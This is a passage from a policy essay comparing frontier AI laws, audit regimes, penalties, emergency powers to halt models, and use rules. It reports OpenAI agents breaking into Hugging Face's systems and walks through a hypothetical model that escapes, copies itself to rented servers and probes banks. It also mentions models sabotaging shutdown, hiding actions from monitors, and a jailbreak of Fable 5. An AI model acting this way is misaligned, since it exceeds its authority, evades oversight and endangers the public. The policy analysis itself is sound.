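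The abilities are also hard to define. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring report that one of its criteria is the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July, using at least one model already on sale. If this criterion were enough by itself, the bill would ban existing products.

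The EU combines the two approaches. It presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this with evidence about the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it. This is probably the best design available, though it needs officials who understand the models well enough to use it.

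### What to require

The central duty in most of these laws is to adopt a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish one and comply with it. The framework would have to explain which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for, how it tests for them and how the results affect its decisions about releasing a model or using it internally. It would also have to cover the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents. Because developers write their own frameworks, each can fit its methods to its own models, and legislators don't have to write technical rules that would soon be out of date.

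The weakness is that the developer writes the standard it must meet. If it promises to halt a release at a particular test score, a prosecutor can hold it to that number. A promise to take "appropriate measures" carries much less legal risk, so company lawyers will favour vague language. California's SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover and leaves the substance to the developer. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year.

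A developer can also rewrite its framework. The bill gives the developer 30 days after a material change to publish a justification, so it could weaken a safeguard, release a model and explain the change later. Requiring the explanation 30 days before the change would close this gap.

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The FRONTIER Act prescribes no tests and lets outside verifiers propose their own methods when they apply for a licence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this arrangement, argues that such testing can keep pace with the science because competing verifiers will improve their methods.

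A developer could get around a testing duty by changing the model after the test. The bill therefore requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights. Many small updates could still add up to a large change without any of them counting as substantial. The Under Secretary, who would write the detailed criteria, could prevent this by measuring changes since the last assessment instead of since the last update.

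The security duty requires developers to protect model weights from theft, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. It applies only to weights that are not public. The bill lets developers publish their weights, but they have to assess the risk first.

Published reports let researchers and customers check a company's claims. Developers may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must explain why and give the Under Secretary the full version. An official can then check whether a company has labeled an embarrassing test result a trade secret to hide it.

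None of these duties makes a company wait for permission to release a model. It could publish its report on release day, and the verifier would work alongside it all year without approving each release. The duties would cause almost no direct delay, so the objection that the bill would let China take the lead is weak. But customers might get a dangerous model before any outsider had examined it. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models and thinks private audits are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A 30-day review, like any test before release, would delay sales but not research.

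### The main laws compared

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk (enforceable since August 2026) | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Commission can demand information and test models |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | Developer describes its use of outside assessors |
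| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same as in California | Nearly the same, plus registration | New state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety and transparency duties similar to California's | Annual audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | Systems from 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring | Developer sends results to the science ministry |
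| China's generative AI rules (since August 2023) | Public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Internet regulator reviews the filing |
| California's SB 813 (2025 version) | Developers that volunteer | Certification in return for a defence in some lawsuits | Private bodies approved by the state |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 version) | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state, rules of conduct | Public can report misconduct |
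| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest |

The state laws resemble one another because their drafters borrowed from earlier ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) mentions that the Illinois legislature passed its bill shortly before the federal draft appeared. The Illinois bill added an audit requirement that California's law lacks. SB 813 and AB 1405 are different because they deal mainly with the people who do the checking.

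China's rules come closest to requiring a licence. In practice, a company can't open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the regulator has accepted its filing. The technical standard for assessing the chatbot before filing requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions, mostly about political content, discrimination and personal rights. Models used only within a company are exempt. Chinese developers therefore face a delay before release that American developers do not, although the assessment does little to prevent a catastrophe.

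### Auditor independence

The FRONTIER Act has two outside checks. The annual audit establishes whether a company followed its own framework, but a company could fully follow a poor one. The licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office defines "good enough" as having expected benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage, the expected loss is $5 billion, so a model with $6 billion in expected benefits would pass, even if its customers got the benefits and strangers bore the risk. The bill does not specify how to value a death or whose estimate of the benefits to trust. Aviation regulators instead set a ceiling on risk. Designers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which conventionally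 means a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. A ceiling would be harder to argue away, but nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI disaster nearly that precisely.

The rules for the two checks are as follows.

| | Annual audit | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, from licensed organisations |
| Who pays | The developer; payment can't depend on the result | The developer, as client; regulators must write conflict-of-interest rules |
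| Access | All information reasonably necessary, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | Unredacted records, staff and systems; the verifier must report any material limit |
| Frequency | Every year | A report at least every six months |
| After a bad finding | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The developer replies within 14 days, the verifier judges the reply within 7 more, and Commerce gets the result by day 30 |

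The access rights would be an improvement because a verifier could demand the kind of records that METR saw only with OpenAI's consent after the Hugging Face attack. Limits on note-taking might still make an audit much slower.

The greater weakness is that the developer picks and pays its own verifier, so a strict verifier may lose the contract to a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this conflict of interest in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were about 80% less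 likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is far easier to measure than the safety of a frontier model, so an AI verifier could more easily be lenient without anyone noticing.

To counter this, the FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. That gives verifiers a good reason to report faults. But they may still be lenient, because they could lose a client at any time and a catastrophe that exposes their leniency may never happen. Victims could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Legislators could copy the Gujarat design by having Commerce assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already lets the Under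 Secretary collect fees for registration.

A shortage of verifiers could undermine the system as well. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, warns of a market in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. Commerce would also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two other firms could take over the work. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the market every year.

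The largest developers must hire a verifier within a year of Commerce licensing the first available one, so the shortage could stop the duty from ever starting. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed three months later, the companies would have until March 2029. If nobody qualified for a licence, they would have no deadline. The bill would avoid this problem if it set a fixed date and let government testers substitute for licensed verifiers.

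The bill's largest gap is perhaps its handling of bad findings. The developer has to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but no provision plainly requires it to carry them out. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then issue an emergency order. For a serious fault that is not yet an emergency, the government has few tools beyond publicity and a further assessment. A clause on "circumstances mandating corrective action" might give regulators some power, but its scope is unclear. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier. A power to order a specific repair by a set date, with a quick appeal, would meet that request.

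Despite these gaps, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The bill goes much further than California's law, which lets developers describe their own use of outsiders.

### Penalties

The maximum fines differ enormously. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, they would be:

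| Law | Maximum penalty | Amount for this company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million for one violation lasting 30 days |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
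| South Korea | 30 million won | About $20,000 |

South Korea's fine is negligible for this company, which earns $1 million every 26 minutes. The government has said it will not impose the fine during a grace period of at least a year.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money when

F × d > G

where F is the fine, d the chance of detection and G the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the company saves $50 million by neglecting a duty for a month and has a 25% chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $200 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation gives an expected loss of only $7.5 million, against $150 million under the EU's maximum. American enforcers could also count several violations, seek a court injunction and embarrass the company in public. Still, penalties that rise with turnover are better suited to companies that grow this quickly. More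 inspections would help as well, since doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine.

Penalties also work only if someone is willing to impose them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports. State enforcement matters when a federal administration is reluctant to act. But a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's case, and a weak federal settlement could end it. The system would be failing if federal suits repeatedly followed state ones and ended in small payments.

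### Why voluntary promises weaken

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with companies to legislation. In February 2026 it called a Republican bill in Utah "unfixable" and helped to stop it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill used the same compute threshold as California. On 29 September the president signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) and announced an accord with leading developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them. Five days later, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported on a new body under Jay Clayton.

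The companies promised internal controls on their models, an outside auditor and a board committee to review compliance. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and set the first dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should stop models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways".
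- By 31 January 2027, companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls.
- By the same date, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The accord's main advantage is speed. Companies are to hire auditors about three months after signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow a year after enactment. The accord also lets companies change their methods without waiting for a regulator. But under the published milestones, each company chooses its own auditor, auditors are not guaranteed access, and a bad report carries no consequence. The wording on board committees is even weaker, since companies need only aim to meet the date.

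Competition makes safety promises hard to keep. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. The company removed that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company that pauses alone loses the most ground when its rivals are close, which is also when it is most tempted to cut precautions. A pledge that lapses in a close race therefore doesn't protect the public when protection is most needed. Anthropic still paused some higher-risk training in August 2026 after dropping its promise, but without the promise, the decision was entirely up to the company.

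Laws that hold developers to safety frameworks they wrote themselves offer only limited protection. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can weaken the framework as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. Only minimum requirements set by someone other than the developers can prevent every company from lowering its standards to match the least careful one.

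A national law would hold a careful company's domestic rivals to the same minimum standards. The FRONTIER Act would also cover foreign developers that operate in American commerce and cross its thresholds.

Congress could begin by requiring the companies to hire outside auditors. They have already agreed to do this within weeks, so they will find it hard to argue that the requirement would make the country lose its lead. The law would also have to guarantee the auditor access, set a deadline for fixing problems and penalize companies that miss it, none of which the accord does. If a company has named no auditor by January, or has hired one that depends on it for other business, legislators will have early evidence of how reliable the voluntary promises are.

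## Keeping the power to stop a dangerous model

Fines come after the damage, and incident reports may arrive days after a developer notices a problem. Neither will stop a model that is already attacking a bank or helping someone make a weapon. The developer may also disagree that its model is dangerous, or may want to stop it but be unable to. Governments therefore need the power to issue emergency orders, and developers need the technical ability to obey them.

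Legislators have to decide what triggers an order to stop a model, who issues it, whether it covers training and internal use as well as release, and how it is reviewed and lifted. An official who can act alone on slight evidence will be quick but may abuse the power, while a court that demands strong evidence will reduce that risk but may act too late.

### The main proposals

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines this as a present or impending risk of a single incident above the threshold that California and New York also use (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The incident must involve one of these causes:

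- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or a user.

In October 2026, Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft uses the same figures for deaths and damage. The main difference is that Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the halt. The draft also covers fewer causes: cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developer's controls. It would probably not cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas.

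Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could reply that its bill would be such a law, but that won't convince critics who find the draft weak.

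A third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after an incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July. An incident can be a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no one was hurt.

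The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model, but only within the EU market. Doing so would not stop an American company from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

| | Trigger | Who decides | What it can stop | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use and release, wholly or partly | Expires after 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable) |
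| Anthropic's draft | Similar risk, fewer causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release and use | Court decides |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Operation of the model and access to it | No fixed end; company can appeal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None; applies to all developers | Congress | Superintelligence for good, other advanced development for a time | Pause ends once a new agency has rules in place |
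| EU AI Act | Commission finds action necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Availability in the EU | Commission lifts it, or EU courts annul it |

### The technical means to obey

An order is useless if the company can't carry it out, so the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, or suspend particular accounts. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that would cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also mentions slowing a system down, which is often better than shutting it off because hospitals or power companies may depend on the model. The bill would have regulators consider gradual measures, including a switch to a backup system or an earlier version.

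After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records so that investigators could find out what went wrong. It would also have to confirm that it had complied, and the government would check. A fine of up to $20 million a day for disobeying would give the company a strong reason to prepare. Legislators could also require a yearly drill, because a company that has never tried to shut down its largest model may discover too late that doing so takes several days.

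### An escaped model, step by step

Suppose a new model escapes during an internal exercise at a very large American developer. It copies itself to rented servers and starts probing several banks' payment systems, but has not yet done any damage. On day 0, an outside evaluator concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft give the evaluator 72 hours to inform Commerce. Assume the evaluator takes the full 72 hours and Commerce needs another day to decide.

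Under the FRONTIER Act, the procedure would then run as follows:

1. On day 4, the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has until day 14 to apply for a hearing.
3. The Secretary, or a hearing officer whom the Secretary appoints, has up to 30 days to hold the hearing and rule, which could take until day 44.
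4. The provisional order expires on day 49. The Secretary must replace it with a final order before then, backed by a full written finding.
5. The final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. The developer can now challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Before this point, courts could hear only constitutional claims.

The gap between steps 3 and 4 is dangerously short. If the ruling came a week late, the provisional order would have expired, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. A second provisional order would require materially different facts. The government could therefore lose its power over a model that was still just as dangerous. The bill could avoid this by keeping the first order in force until the Secretary rules.

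Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would go to the judge on day 4, and the developer could legally keep running the model until the judge ruled. Neither CNA nor Business Today reports a deadline for the ruling. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, but a judge who wanted to hear experts from both sides might take weeks.

The longer the delay in stopping the model, the greater the chance of disaster. If the model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster on each day it runs, the chance that one happens before the halt on day *n* is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

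| When the halt takes effect | Chance that disaster comes first |
|---|---|
| Day 2 (evaluator reports within 24 hours) | 10% |
| Day 4 (Secretary's order) | 19% |
| Day 5 (judge rules in one day) | 23% |
| Day 18 (judge rules in two weeks) | 60% |

A judge who rules quickly adds little danger, so the objection to Anthropic's draft applies mainly to a court without a deadline. The 72 hours that both proposals give the evaluator add more delay than one day in court would. Legislators could shorten the evaluator's limit to 24 hours, let Commerce's order take effect immediately and require a judge to confirm the order within a week.

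Either procedure could also fail to apply. Commerce would have to show that a model which has only probed some banks could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents caused far less damage than that when they broke into Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no such figure for loss of control, but it excludes incidents during "structured testing", and this model escaped from an exercise. Regulators could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, but the developer's lawyers would dispute that.

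The most serious gap is that a FRONTIER Act order might not stop escaped copies of a model. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not a cloud company that unknowingly rents servers to the escaped model. The developer might also claim that a runaway copy is not part of its "development, deployment, or internal use", the three activities an order can stop. The government would need a separate power to make cloud companies find and shut down copies, and help from other countries if any were running abroad.

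### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has already taken frontier models out of use without any of these laws. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and disabled both models that night.

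HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the letter. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, and has done so fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Harvard Law Review points out that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner prompts its model and gets a reply.

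The US government's order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some accounts say the government shut the models down for everyone, but CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) states that the order did not require a general shutdown. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all its customers, including Americans. A company that could verify its users' nationality might have obeyed the order with much less disruption.

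The reason for the order is less clear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5* says the letter cited an "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence. Anthropic learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the method, but that claim rests on anonymous sources.

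Anthropic says eight other models could produce the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers. The company stood to gain from this result, but the government published no evidence against it. Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global reports. He also said such letters do not need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

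The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed blocked although it had more safeguards, which Fortune (2026) takes as a sign that officials were wary of wide access. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

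The episode shows that a determined government can halt a model within hours. But the letter was secret, and the company had to negotiate to learn what would satisfy the government. An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them.

### Bans on superintelligence

Some legislators would rather forbid the most dangerous systems than wait for an emergency. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could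 face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

The main advantage of a ban over an emergency order is that it does not depend on anyone spotting the danger in time. But existing models might also meet criteria in the definition of superintelligence besides the one on unauthorised break-ins. The definition includes systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

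The length of the pause is another problem. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it took a year to open. If China kept going, an American lead of 120 days would be gone a third of the way through a one-year pause. Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls to stop other countries, but their pause would start before any agreement existed. In the earlier game, a one-sided pause was worthwhile only if a second racer added a lot of danger.

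Two narrower proposals target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. Crowell & Moring report that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both it and superintelligence, and that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until Congress puts other safeguards in place. Companies already use AI heavily in their research, so any such law would have to define how much human involvement is enough. None of these proposals looks likely to pass soon. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes support for the Sanders bill as unclear, and Trump could veto the bill.

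### Objections to an emergency power

A president could use an emergency power to punish a company he dislikes. The June order applied to Anthropic, which the administration had banned from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA. The earlier ban doesn't show that the order was politically motivated, but the secrecy of the letter made that suspicion hard to dispel. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

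The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and to publish final orders. But provisional orders need not be published, and one could keep a model out of use for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June suspension, before a court examined the evidence. A hostile official could seriously harm a company without breaking the law, which is a good reason for a judge to review orders early.

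The bill would also bar anyone in the federal government, including the president, from halting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. But an official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. The June letter cited military intelligence, so a similar letter might still be legal. Congress could close this gap by applying the same safeguards to any order that keeps Americans from using a model, whatever its stated purpose.

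Others argue that orders will come too late. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* claims that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breakout in July. Officials can't halt a model if nobody knows it has escaped, so an emergency power needs constant monitoring and automatic limits that cut off an agent without waiting for a government order. The power also has to cover training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began.

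An order to halt a model can do little once the model has been copied abroad. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the halted model's outputs, but a Chinese laboratory with no American business could ignore it. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The power is therefore most useful before release, while the developer holds the only copy. After release, officials should ask whether the model can do harm that other available models can't, because halting an American model mostly inconveniences its users if a Chinese model can do the same harm.

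The last objection is that a halt helps foreign developers, but the June order probably lost the country very little ground. It affected two models from one company, while OpenAI and Google carried on. If all American research had stopped, the nineteen days would have been 16% of a 120-day lead. Anthropic did lose sales, and some foreign customers may have begun to doubt American suppliers. The Next Web reports that several outlets linked the reversal to worries about foreign rivals, which officials have not confirmed. If they are right, competitive pressure may also lead a government to lift an order too early. The warning sign would be a model returning to use without published evidence that the developer has fixed the fault.

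## Setting ethical limits on how AI is used

The power to stop a dangerous model does nothing for people whom a safe one harms, for example through discrimination or surveillance. Laws against such harms mostly regulate how people use AI, and they rely on six main tools:

| Tool | How it protects people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Forbids a practice | EU AI Act's prohibited practices |
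| High-risk duties | Allow a sensitive use under conditions | EU AI Act's rules on hiring, credit and policing |
| Human review | Makes a person take or confirm the decision | California's No Robo Bosses Act |
| Impact assessment | Makes an organisation look for likely harm beforehand | China's ethics-review measures |
| Disclosure | Tells people that they are dealing with AI or its output | EU rules on marking AI-made content |
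| Right to complain | Lets a person challenge the system or its result | EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention |

### Bans

The EU has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child.

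The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €1.4 billion.

Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, says the bans cover use as well as sale. According to the American firm Paul, Weiss, a system is banned if it is intended to make such images, as "nudifier" apps are, or if it produces them foreseeably and reproducibly because its developer has not taken reasonable safety measures. A general image generator with good filters should therefore stay legal even if one user finds an obscure way around them. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, notes that the new bans carry the Act's highest penalties.

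A ban suits a practice that no safeguard could make acceptable, but it is a poor tool for hiring or lending software, which can treat people more fairly or less fairly than a human would.

### A hiring system from design to complaint

For these uses the EU sets conditions. Suppose that a Dutch company builds software to rank job applicants and sells it to a German retailer. Under the AI Act's high-risk duties, which will apply to hiring from December 2027 after a postponement, the process would run as follows:

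1. The developer decides whether its product is high-risk. Recruitment software is on the Act's list. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify for an exemption, but one that profiles applicants could not.
2. It looks for risks and checks its data for bias. Suppose that the software shortlists 120 of 600 men in a test (20%) but only 48 of 400 equally qualified women (12%). The women's rate is 60% of the men's. The developer finds that the model penalises career breaks, and corrects this.
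3. It writes technical documentation and instructions, builds in automatic logs, and designs the software so that a person can oversee and override it.
4. It assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the product in an EU database. Hiring systems do not need an outside inspection.
5. The retailer assigns trained staff to oversee the software, keeps the logs for at least six months and tells applicants that it is using a high-risk system.
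6. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the software's role in the decision. She can also complain to the national regulator, which can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover.

The Act does not set a maximum acceptable difference between groups. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, and this software would have failed it. Tests for ethnic bias are harder because they need sensitive data that EU privacy law normally protects. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

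Self-assessment keeps costs down, but a careless developer may approve a flawed product. A job applicant can't see how the software treated other applicants, so her complaint will rarely prove discrimination unless the regulator examines the logs. Regulators should inspect some systems without waiting for complaints. If the EU database contains few hiring products while many are on sale, developers are probably claiming exemptions too freely.

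### Human review

EU privacy law gives people some protection against decisions made solely by a machine. California's legislature passed a more specific rule, the No Robo Bosses Act, at the end of its 2026 session. The act would stop employers from firing or disciplining anyone based solely on an AI decision, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. If an automated system did most of the evaluation, a person would have to review and corroborate the result. Workers could find out whether their employer had used AI against them and ask to see the data.

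Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools and to restrictions he considered too broad. He also expected the state's privacy regulations to deal with part of the problem. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, says those regulations cover notice, access to data and the right to opt out.

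A supervisor can satisfy a rule requiring human review by just clicking "approve". If software flags 200 workers a week and the supervisor has five hours to review them, each worker gets 90 seconds. An Amsterdam appeal court found in 2023 that Uber's human review of some drivers' dismissals was little more than symbolic. Reviewers need time, access to the underlying evidence and permission to disagree. If they uphold the software's decision in all of several thousand cases, the review is probably a formality.

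Human review also helps only people whose cases reach a human. A manager who reads only the 100 top-ranked applications will never see a good candidate ranked 400th. A company can check whether it is missing good candidates by having staff read a random sample of the rejected applications.

### Impact assessments and disclosure

Reviewing decisions one at a time can miss a fault that affects the whole system. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and one of its risk models used nationality as a factor. An impact assessment might have caught this before any parent had to complain. Under the AI Act, public bodies will have to assess how most high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, but most private employers, including the German retailer, won't have to.

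According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, measures China issued in March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks to set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk work that affects behaviour, emotions or health. These reviews have little effect if the organisation has already bought the system or if nobody has the authority to reject it.

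Disclosure is cheaper. Under the AI Act, developers must mark AI-made images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the British law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The marks help platforms and newspapers identify synthetic material, but a fraudster can use a modified open-weight model that doesn't add them.

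Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not protect a lonely user from becoming dependent on it. So China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, also regulate how companion chatbots and digital characters behave. Providers must give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. They must also quickly identify and respond to risks to users. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the rules to worries about manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older adults. Some of these requirements are hard to enforce because a company that earns money from long conversations has little reason to notice dependence.

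### How much these rules cost in competition

A rule on how AI is used puts domestic developers at less of a disadvantage than a rule on its development might. The AI Act binds foreign sellers too, as the law firm Cooley notes, so an American company selling hiring software to a German retailer has the same duties as a Dutch company. The Act also exempts scientific research, and its duties on hiring software don't delay the training of a frontier model, so they would barely shorten a 120-day lead.

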